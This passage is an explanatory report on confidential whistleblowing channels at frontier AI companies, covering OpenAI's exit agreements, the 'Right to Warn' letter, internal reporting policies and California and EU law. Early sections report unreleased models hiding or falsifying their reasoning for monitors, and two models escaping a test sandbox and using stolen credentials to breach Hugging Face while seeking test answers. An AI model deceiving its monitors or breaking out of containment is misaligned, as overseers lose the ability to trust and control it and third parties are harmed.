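# Confidential channels for safety disclosures by employees of AI companies

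## Why AI employees' safety concerns collide with company secrecy

Confidential disclosure channels let employees report a danger at work while revealing their identity to few people or no one. In the AI industry, they matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Employees there often see safety problems before anyone else, but they have usually signed confidentiality agreements that forbid them to share the company's non-public information. These agreements may therefore bar the people best placed to give a warning from giving it. The conflict became widely known only in May 2024, when journalists published the terms OpenAI set for departing employees.

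### What insiders know

Employees can work with models that outsiders have never used, because developers test models internally before selling them and never sell some of them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public products, and that these models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't rerun the tests, so readers have to take much of the account on trust.

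Test results also stay inside AI companies. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) argues that the people who helped build a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. Governments can also learn about these risks through pre-release evaluations, outside audits and incident reports, but as of mid-2025 the United States required hardly any of these.

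The public sometimes learns of a security lapse only because the victim notices it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI said it had never intended to release one of the two models, a research prototype. If a model escapes its test environment and harms nobody, the only traces may be in the developer's own logs.

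Employees may also know whether a company has kept its own safety promises. Frontier developers publish policies that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be too dangerous. Outsiders can compare the policy with the finished product, but they see little of what happened in between. In two disputes over OpenAI's commitments, the people who could have settled the matter worked at the company. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments, and with them California's new AI safety law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Later, several outside experts thought that the Hugging Face breach might have crossed the threshold that OpenAI's policy calls "critical", at which the company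 had pledged to pause development. At the end of July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the breach had crossed it.

### Reports, recipients and labels

A report is confidential if its recipient knows who made it and must limit who else finds out, and anonymous if the recipient does not know who made it. Suppose an engineer discovers that her team skipped a safety test. If she tells the compliance officer in person, and he must keep her name from her manager, her report is confidential. If she sends the same facts through an unsigned web form, her report is anonymous. In person she can answer the officer's questions, but she depends on his discretion. With the unsigned form she does not depend on him, but her manager may still guess who sent it if only three people knew about the test.

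Employees can make both kinds of report through an internal channel, such as a hotline, a compliance officer or a board committee, or to an external recipient, such as a regulator, a lawyer, a nonprofit or a journalist. In either case, the employee's main fear is retaliation, which covers dismissal, demotion or any other harm the employer does to her because of the report.

A sensitivity designation is a decision that only certain people may see or share certain information. For example, an official may classify a document as secret, or a manager may restrict a test result to a single team. A company can restrict the fact an engineer wants to report, often before she has thought of reporting it.

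### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

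The ban on criticism was a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company even when it rests on public facts. It was broader than a confidentiality agreement in one respect, since a former employee could break it without revealing any secret. The timing made it look worse, because OpenAI had just disbanded its team on long-term AI risks, and Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

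Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Days later Vox obtained leaked company papers. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the threat to equity, which suggested that he did know. He may have signed them without reading them closely, and whether he knew remains in dispute. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov stated in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the company's practices and his part in them. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

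OpenAI withdrew the terms on 23 May. In a memo to former employees, which CNBC saw and NBC Los Angeles carried, the company promised that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed. It also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had made the same promise in return. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore referred to a majority of past employees, not all.

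The withdrawal restored the freedom to criticise but left the duty of confidentiality in place. In a thread that InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* quotes, former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton wrote that OpenAI's sign-on agreements had historically threatened employees with the loss of vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. He wrote that employees could still fear dismissal and a lawsuit for damages, and that someone who realised the company had broken a commitment had "no one to turn to but the company itself".

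### The "Right to Warn" letter

Hilton was one of thirteen people who published an open letter on 4 June 2024. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees, Time reported, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Three of the best-known researchers in the field, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the text. In it Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked advanced AI companies to commit to four things:

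1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism, including criticism addressed to the public, so long as employees protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
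4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Only the fourth asks a company to tolerate a breach of confidence, and the signatories attached conditions. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. They also wrote that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but should stay free to go to the public until then. The letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. An employer and a worried employee could easily disagree about that, and the employee's right to publish would depend on the answer.

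OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. It pointed out that it had already removed the non-disparagement clause. It cited its decision to delay the wide release of its voice-cloning and video models as evidence that it did not release products without safeguards. The reply did not address anonymous reporting to outsiders or confidential information about risks.

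Hilton and colleagues also explained that existing law was inadequate because ordinary whistleblower protections concentrate on illegal activity, and no regulation yet covered many of the risks they had in mind. Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with a hypothetical case. A company's routine internal test shows that, with some jailbreaking (prompting designed to get round a model's safeguards), its new model will plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could easily circumvent, and misdescribes the test results in public. A resourceful prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but before one it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. An employee fired for reporting the results in confidence to a government agency might therefore have had no remedy. California's statute,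 the main state law that Bullock and Arnold examined, protected only reports of law-breaking, though California has since added protection for some reports of danger.

### Two interests in one fact

The case for letting employees speak is that the people a dangerous model could harm have no other way to learn about it in time. Hilton and colleagues argue that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and cannot all be relied on to volunteer what they know.

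AI companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. One is to protect trade secrets, which are information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner protects with reasonable measures. A training method that took years to develop is worth much less once a competitor has it. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection for whistleblowers, warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees steal technical secrets and give them to rivals. Secrecy can also protect the public. A flaw in a company's security might let a hostile government or a criminal group copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that allow whoever holds them to run it, so the public also has reason to want the details kept secret, at least until the company has fixed the flaw.

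The jailbreak in the invented case falls under both interests. The prompts that made the model plan an attack are the best evidence that its safeguards fail, but publishing them would give attackers instructions. If the employee published her conclusion without the prompts, readers would have only her word for it, and the company could deny the claim without fear of contradiction. A recipient who can examine the prompts and is bound to keep them secret could check her claim without helping attackers, which is why much of the argument concerns who that recipient should be.

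The two sides are closer in principle than they sound. The 2024 signatories accepted the protection of trade secrets, but objected to letting a company that might be at fault decide what its employees may say.

### Why the matter grew sharper in 2026

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers responsible for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic left within days of one another in February 2026. Public resignations over safety were already familiar by then. After the Hugging Face breach in July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown but were not yet asking for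 a change of speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, so the statement was not simply a protest by staff against management.

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years in research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and posted accusations that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates the posts to Monday 7 September, while *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) dates them to Tuesday and says they reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two senior researchers still at Anthropic backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning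 superintelligence, which means making systems far more capable than people do what their developers intend. Samuel Marks, who said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

People inside the companies already knew this. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also voiced their worries openly, and a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, set out to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Some employees urged executives to pause development. The executives had reasons to hesitate. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Chinese competitors were close behind, and an agreement among American companies to slow down together might break antitrust law. Altman still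 told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

By the end of November, a month after dismissals at OpenAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken further steps. Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Six days before these statements, Mills had reported that researchers and other employees feared executives would choose profits over safety.

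The employees who spoke under their own names in September mostly gave judgements and probabilities, or described incidents that the companies had already disclosed. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan came closest to inside information. The detailed claims about how unreleased models behave in tests came two months later, from people who would speak to a reporter only anonymously.

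## How reporting channels inside AI companies work

Several people read an employee's report before anything changes, and each of them might work out who wrote it. Among frontier developers, OpenAI has published the fullest description of its process, so this section uses that process to trace what happens to the engineer who discovers that her team skipped a safety test. Suppose that only she and two colleagues know the test was skipped.

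### Filing the report

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, which took its present form on 12 January 2026, applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It separates two kinds of report. Misconduct means breaking the law or a company policy, or creating a workplace health and safety risk. An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The company's examples include weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Someone raising a safety concern therefore does not have to show that anyone broke the law, and needs only a reasonable belief that the concern deserves more attention.

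OpenAI employees can report misconduct to their manager, HR, Compliance, Legal or the security investigators. They can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline run by Compliance that accepts anonymous written and spoken reports. OpenAI prefers that employees first raise safety concerns in ordinary working discussions, because resolving such concerns takes a lot of context. If they are uncomfortable doing that or the concern remains unresolved, they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line.

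The route she chooses determines who knows her name at the outset. Her manager would know it at once, and he may be the person who decided to skip the test. A Compliance officer would also know it, but is less likely to have a stake in the team's deadline. She can use the Integrity Line without giving her name to anyone. OpenAI (2026) says in its announcement of the revised policy that the line has run around the clock since April 2024. The line falls short of the anonymous route that the "Right to Warn" letter demanded two months later, because reports go only to Compliance, whose staff help decide who else learns of them.

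### How colleagues could recognise the reporter

OpenAI promises that it cannot access the metadata of an anonymous report, the technical traces that could show who sent it. Compliance can ask the sender questions through the reporting line, and the sender can answer there without giving a name. The sender may also refuse a request to meet the investigators.

None of this disguises what the report says. From a date, a file name or a phrase used in a meeting, a manager may be able to tell which of the three people who knew about the skipped test wrote it. The company's computer records may narrow the list further if they show who opened the test results the evening before the report arrived. OpenAI's promise about metadata covers only the line itself, not the laptop on which the engineer typed.

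An anonymous report about a small team is seldom both specific enough to act on and vague enough to protect the employee who makes it. She could leave out details that might identify her, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. She could also wait until more people know about the problem, but a delay is dangerous if the model is about to go on sale.

If an employee who reports a concern gives her name, OpenAI promises to share it only with a limited number of people who need to know. An appendix contains a firmer promise for staff in larger European offices. Unless the law requires it, the company may not reveal a reporter's identity, or any information from which someone could deduce it, to anyone beyond authorised personnel without her explicit consent. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI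 companies, criticises this difference in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), because employees elsewhere cannot tell whether OpenAI would ask for their consent.

Employees can reveal themselves as potential whistleblowers just by showing interest in a reporting channel. AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, cites at least one former insider who said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI does not name the company, and a single recollection cannot show how common the practice is. But it suggests why one respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures.

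### Triage and investigation

Compliance next has to classify the report. An intentional violation of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct, while the examples of an AI Safety Concern include a gap in the launch process and a failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework. The skipped test could fit either category, depending on whether the team meant to break a rule, which the engineer may not know.

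The label matters because only reports labeled misconduct lead to a formal investigation. For those reports, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest and assigns a team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or the lawyers who work with Security. The investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved, then judges whether someone broke the law or a policy. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. Interviews can expose an anonymous reporter, because the engineer's two colleagues will hear questions that show what the investigator already knows and may well guess who reported it.

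When someone raises a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team consults subject experts and asks whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they have and take no further action. Otherwise, it can take the matter to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

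That approach has some merit, because people who work on the same model can disagree in good faith about whether it is safe enough, and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule either side. Treating every such disagreement as an accusation would discourage people from voicing it. But the standard is procedural. If senior executives knew that the team had skipped the safety test and chose to launch anyway, Compliance could find that the right people had made an informed decision and close the case, even though the danger that worried the engineer remained.

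Consulting experts also means more people see the report. AIWI notes that OpenAI does not specify whether these experts come from inside or outside the company. If they are insiders, those best able to judge a skipped test may work near the person who reported it. Compliance could reduce the risk of exposing that person by sending the experts a reworded question instead of the report, or by requesting the same test records from several teams at once.

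### Feedback, the board and protection afterwards

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. After some cases, including those about retaliation or harassment, it may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has retaliated against them. AIWI praises these deadlines as an answer to its criticism that employees heard nothing after reporting. However, the deadlines are in the policy's section on misconduct. For anonymous safety concerns, OpenAI promises that Compliance will follow up and tell the reporter when the review is over, but it sets no deadline.

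Serious allegations of misconduct may reach the board's Audit Committee, and safety concerns may reach its Safety and Security Committee. Staff below the board decide which reports each committee receives. AIWI found no way for a dissatisfied employee to appeal or to contact the safety committee directly.

The company forbids retaliation, including dismissal, isolation and reduced responsibilities, and threatens to discipline anyone who retaliates. The ban excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Employers need this exception because reporting a concern should not shield an employee from criticism of poor work. But the exception covers areas where employees expect retaliation. One insider said in AIWI's survey that the likely result of an official report was "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A poor performance review three months after a report could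 be honest or vindictive, and the employee would struggle to prove which.

It is unclear whether an employee could go to court to enforce a promise made in her company's internal policy. AIWI explains that an American company's internal policy usually creates enforceable rights only if it does so explicitly, and that standard employment contracts let the employer dismiss staff at will. If the policy gave her no enforceable rights, she would depend on statutes, which protect only some reports.

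An employee may also get into trouble for how she gathers her evidence. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes mishandling restricted data and giving confidential information to third parties without authorisation, so a colleague could use the same Integrity Line to report her. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in early October 2026 for what it called mishandling sensitive information, and the employees called that reason a pretext.

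### What California and the European Union require

Two laws set minimum standards for internal reporting channels. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and added section 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code. It requires large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to run a reasonable internal process for anonymously reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires companies in every industry with 50 or more workers to have channels for reporting certain breaches of EU law.

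| | SB 53 (large developers) | EU Directive | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the channel | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | All the company's workers; it may admit others, such as contractors | All personnel, including contractors |
| Anonymous reports | The company must provide for them | Each member state decides whether companies must accept them | Accepted on the Integrity Line |
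| Acknowledgement | No fixed deadline | Within 7 days | Target of 2 business days for misconduct |
| Feedback | Monthly, on the investigation and on any action taken | Within 3 months of the acknowledgement | Within 30 days for misconduct; at the end of the review for safety concerns |
| Report to leadership | At least quarterly to officers and directors, leaving out anyone the report accuses | No general rule | Case by case |

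A plain web form cannot meet the duty to send monthly updates, because it gives the company no way to write back to the reporter. The usual solution is a mailbox that the reporter opens with a case number and a password. Investigators can also use it to ask her questions.

SB 53 goes furthest on access to the board. If the engineer's report falls under the act, Compliance cannot keep it from the directors, because the company must share disclosures and responses with them every quarter. This partly meets the demand in the 2024 letter for a route to the board. But the company must also share her report with its officers, one of whom may run her division. The act excludes an officer only if the report alleges wrongdoing by that officer, so she may have to accuse an officer of wrongdoing to keep the report from that officer.

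The weakness of California's AI law is that it covers few people. A researcher who runs safety tests very probably qualifies, but a salesperson who overhears that the team skipped a test probably does not. Late amendments narrowed the group of eligible employees, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). OpenAI does not limit who can use its anonymous line in this way, and AIWI urges other companies to copy it.

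AIWI concluded that OpenAI's policy met the core requirements of the California act but did not mention monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors, yearly notice to staff of their rights or a separate path for complaints about senior leaders. These omissions don't prove a violation, because the act requires a company to do most of these things but not to include them in its policy, and AIWI accepts that OpenAI may already do them. The act is also a little more flexible about notices than AIWI suggests, since an employer may either display a notice permanently or send one to each covered employee every year. Still, an engineer deciding whether to trust the reporting channel would want to know that the law entitles her to monthly updates.

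The European rules do more to protect a reporter who gives her name. The company must appoint an impartial person or department to follow up, which at OpenAI is Compliance, and must prevent unauthorised staff from seeing the reports. It must not reveal her identity or any details from which others could infer it. In the case of the skipped test, that could stop an investigator from showing the report to the reporter's manager, even with her name removed. The exception is when the law requires a disclosure that is necessary and proportionate in an official investigation or court case, for instance to let an accused person defend himself. The authorities or the company must normally warn her first.

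### What the other developers have published

Part of Anthropic's whistleblowing policy has been public since December 2025. Accounts differ on whether the policy is public, mainly because they date from different months and refer to different documents. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, reported in *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) that Anthropic had no public policy but planned to share more soon. By 18 December Anthropic had released its "RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy", named after its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) welcomed the document but pointed out that it covered only suspected breaches of those rules, and that Anthropic's other whistleblowing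 policies were still private. A page that Anthropic updated on 23 July 2026 summarises its arrangements in a paragraph but does not set out a full policy.

In that paragraph the company describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products, a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. At Anthropic, the engineer could use the anonymous channel if that policy required the test her team skipped. If it did not, the forum would seem the natural place to raise the issue, but Anthropic does not describe the forum as anonymous. What the anonymous channel covers therefore depends on a policy that the company can and does revise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after a major revision in February. SB 53 addresses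 part of this problem by requiring that covered employees be able to report a catastrophic danger anonymously, whether or not it breaks a company rule.

Anthropic's board has added a safety and risk committee, an obvious place to send serious reports. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

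Much less is known about the other three companies, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records that xAI told the institute it had a policy but kept it private. In January 2026 AIWI listed all three as having yet to publish their policies. Google and Meta do have public codes of conduct that forbid retaliation against staff who report violations. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, as publicly traded companies, to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to report questionable accounting, but it does not require one for reporting a dangerous model. An engineer at either company can find out that reporting is possible, but an outsider cannot check who would read a report about AI risk or how soon the engineer would get an answer.

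### What the ratings measure

AIWI grades companies' transparency on three levels. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than the existence of a policy, perhaps with a contact address. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing the policy, and Level 2 by publishing evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, how satisfied the people who made them were, and what share of those people later left. No company reached Level 2. OpenAI reached Level 1, and Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral were at Level 0.

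AIWI warns that these grades don't measure the quality of a policy or the company's culture or record of retaliation. A company could earn a high grade by publishing a bad policy or figures that show its whistleblowers are unhappy. AIWI separately reviewed the content of OpenAI's policy and found that the 2026 revision, which expanded the policy from three pages to thirteen, fully or partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so the count measures how far the two agree rather than how much AIWI influenced the policy.

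The Future of Life Institute covers more companies, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and combines public documents with a survey. The survey can reveal unpublished details. Anthropic, for example, used it to describe who its policy covered and how it protected confidentiality. But companies are reporting on themselves, and the questionnaire, in Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), covers protections for current full-time employees unless a question specifies otherwise. A good answer may therefore not apply to contractors who test models or researchers who recently left.

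Neither organisation can test a channel by sending a report through it. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies in 2025, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company. AIWI argues that a reporting policy contains no trade secrets because it describes procedures and legal guarantees, which seems right. Level 2 figures could be more sensitive at a small company, where even a count of retaliation complaints might point to a particular person. Still, 54 percent of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

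### Evidence from corporate hotlines

The best evidence on whether internal reporting works comes from outside the AI industry. In a study published in 2020, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, using records from NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for other firms. Companies with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for them. In a summary of the work, Stubben and Welch wrote that each standard deviation of extra use, roughly the step from an average company to one with clearly heavier use, was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent lower settlements over three years.

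The result fits the explanation that managers who hear of problems early can fix them before anyone sues, and it counts against the common assumption that frequent hotline reports are a sign of a badly run company. But Stubben and Welch did not assign hotlines at random, so the reports may not be what kept companies out of court. Well-run firms may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. The sample consists of one vendor's customers, and the complaints range from harassment to fraud. Lawsuits and fines are also a poor measure of the dangers that employees of AI companies worry about most, many of which involve no lawbreaking.

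The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor protection law, pays awards to people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. According to the agency's 2021 report to Congress, cited by AIWI, three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisations. This is good evidence that people who go to a regulator usually try internal channels first. The figure doesn't measure how often internal reports fail, because employees whose companies fixed the problem would have had no reason to go to the SEC and would not be counted.

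AIWI quotes research by Kohn and colleagues that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. If nearly everyone reports internally first, most retaliation cases will involve internal reporters even if that route is no more dangerous than any other. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many people used each route and did not face retaliation.

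### Whose interests do the company's lawyers serve?

Critics of internal channels often object first to the legal department's role. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raises the conflict of interest in OpenAI's earlier arrangement, which ran through its legal team. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those that company lawyers handle. It argues, in a passage quoted by AIWI, that these lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower" and have no duty to pass complaints to the government.

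This is an accurate description of American law. A company's lawyer represents the company. If the engineer tells the lawyer about the skipped test, their conversation may be privileged, which means a court cannot force its disclosure. But the privilege belongs to her employer. If OpenAI later dismissed her and she sued, it could try to withhold the lawyer's notes of what she had reported and when. AIWI found no assurance in the 2026 policy that OpenAI would not do this.

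Defenders of these channels can answer that a lawyer's client is the company, not the executive who made the mistake. Under the professional rules in most American states, a company lawyer who learns that an officer is breaking the law in a way likely to injure the company substantially must normally report it to higher authority, up to the board if necessary. A lawyer who buried the engineer's report to protect her manager would be failing the company. This argument is strong against ordinary cover-ups, but much weaker where a danger is lawful, because the duty concerns violations of law, or where the board already knows about the risk and has accepted it.

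OpenAI has also changed its structure so that Compliance receives safety concerns and coordinates the response, which AIWI says partly answers its objection. Staff can still report misconduct to Legal, and lawyers may still investigate. How well this works depends largely on whom the head of Compliance reports to, and AIWI found the team's independence from Legal, HR and executives unclear. A compliance officer whose pay and promotion depend on the general counsel would have some of the same incentives as a lawyer, but without a lawyer's professional duties.

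There is a practical argument for reporting internally first. Only the company can postpone a launch at a day's notice, and its experts can check the claim without confidential information leaving the company. AIWI notes that Stephen Kohn and Sophie Luskin, of a whistleblower law firm, have stressed the importance of making internal channels mandatory in a proposed federal AI whistleblower law.

AIWI suggests that insiders ask whether senior management is likely to be unaware of the problem, and whether the report supports or conflicts with the company's commercial interests. An internal report is most likely to work when leaders would want to fix the problem if they knew about it, such as a test that one team skipped to meet a deadline. It is least likely to work when the insider objects to a decision that leaders have already made. For high-stakes concerns, AIWI recommends consulting an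 independent lawyer before reporting.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles technical dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has a process for experts who believe their superiors have made a dangerous decision, even if nobody has broken a rule. Company hotlines handle this kind of objection badly. The NRC's process, called the Differing Professional Opinion programme, is open to its own staff and contractors. Employees of power companies cannot use it, but they can bring their concerns to the NRC as an outside regulator.

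An NRC employee submits a written statement setting out the agency's position, her own view and what could happen if the agency is wrong. A programme manager checks that the submission qualifies. A senior manager then appoints a panel, normally of three people who were not involved in the decision, including one from a list the employee proposes. The panel interviews her, studies the technical question and writes a report. The senior manager then decides the case in writing, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official. She can also ask the NRC to publish the file with any sensitive passages removed.

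Michael Peck used the process in 2013. He had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, and argued that new findings about nearby earthquake faults meant the reactors should shut down until the operator had shown they could withstand the shaking. The panel disagreed, the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, and the plant kept running. Peck still got a reasoned technical answer, and when the file became public, other engineers could judge both sides.

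At OpenAI, by contrast, an engineer with a similar objection has no say in who reviews it, no right to written reasons and no appeal. A frontier developer could copy these features without revealing secrets to outsiders, by drawing the panel from staff who did not work on the model and sending its report to the board's safety committee. Publishing the file would be harder, since it might describe an unreleased model or a flaw that attackers could use. The NRC's process is also not anonymous. The employee helps choose the panel and argues her case before it, so her managers know who she is. A company that adopted this process would still need an anonymous line for people who are afraid to object openly.

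## Which safety reports the law protects

If the engineer's employer works out that she reported the skipped test and dismisses her, her chances in court depend on whether her report was a protected disclosure. The law forbids employers to punish someone for making a protected disclosure. No single law protects every honest warning about AI. Each law sets conditions on who makes the report, how much evidence that person has, what the report concerns, who receives it and how the employer retaliates. A report must meet all five conditions to be protected under that law.

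The table applies the five conditions to the laws that matter most to staff at frontier developers. All of them are in force except the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is still a bill.

| | Who may report | What | Evidence | Recipients | Forbidden harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of SB 53 | Reasonable cause to believe | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, some colleagues | Retaliation, which the act does not define |
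| Labor Code 1102.5 (California) | Almost all employees | Violations of law | Reasonable cause to believe | Any government agency, superiors, colleagues who can investigate | Retaliation, even for a report the employer only suspects or expects |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law, mishandled dangers, security lapses | Reasonable belief | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, colleagues who can act | Dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting, harassment and other discrimination |
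| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, the self-employed, contractors' staff and others | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | The company and public authorities; the public in some cases | Any direct or indirect retaliation |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud and breaches of securities rules | Reasonable belief | Federal agencies, Congress, superiors, colleagues who can investigate | Dismissal, demotion, threats, harassment and other discrimination |

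### Who counts as a covered employee under SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies seldom publish how many operations they use in training. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. The group has probably grown since, because developers keep training larger models, but an employee may know better than any outsider whether her company has passed the threshold.

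Within such a company, the act's special protection goes to the same group that may use a large developer's anonymous line, the "covered employees" who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The act lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
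- The developer loses control of a model, and someone is killed or injured.
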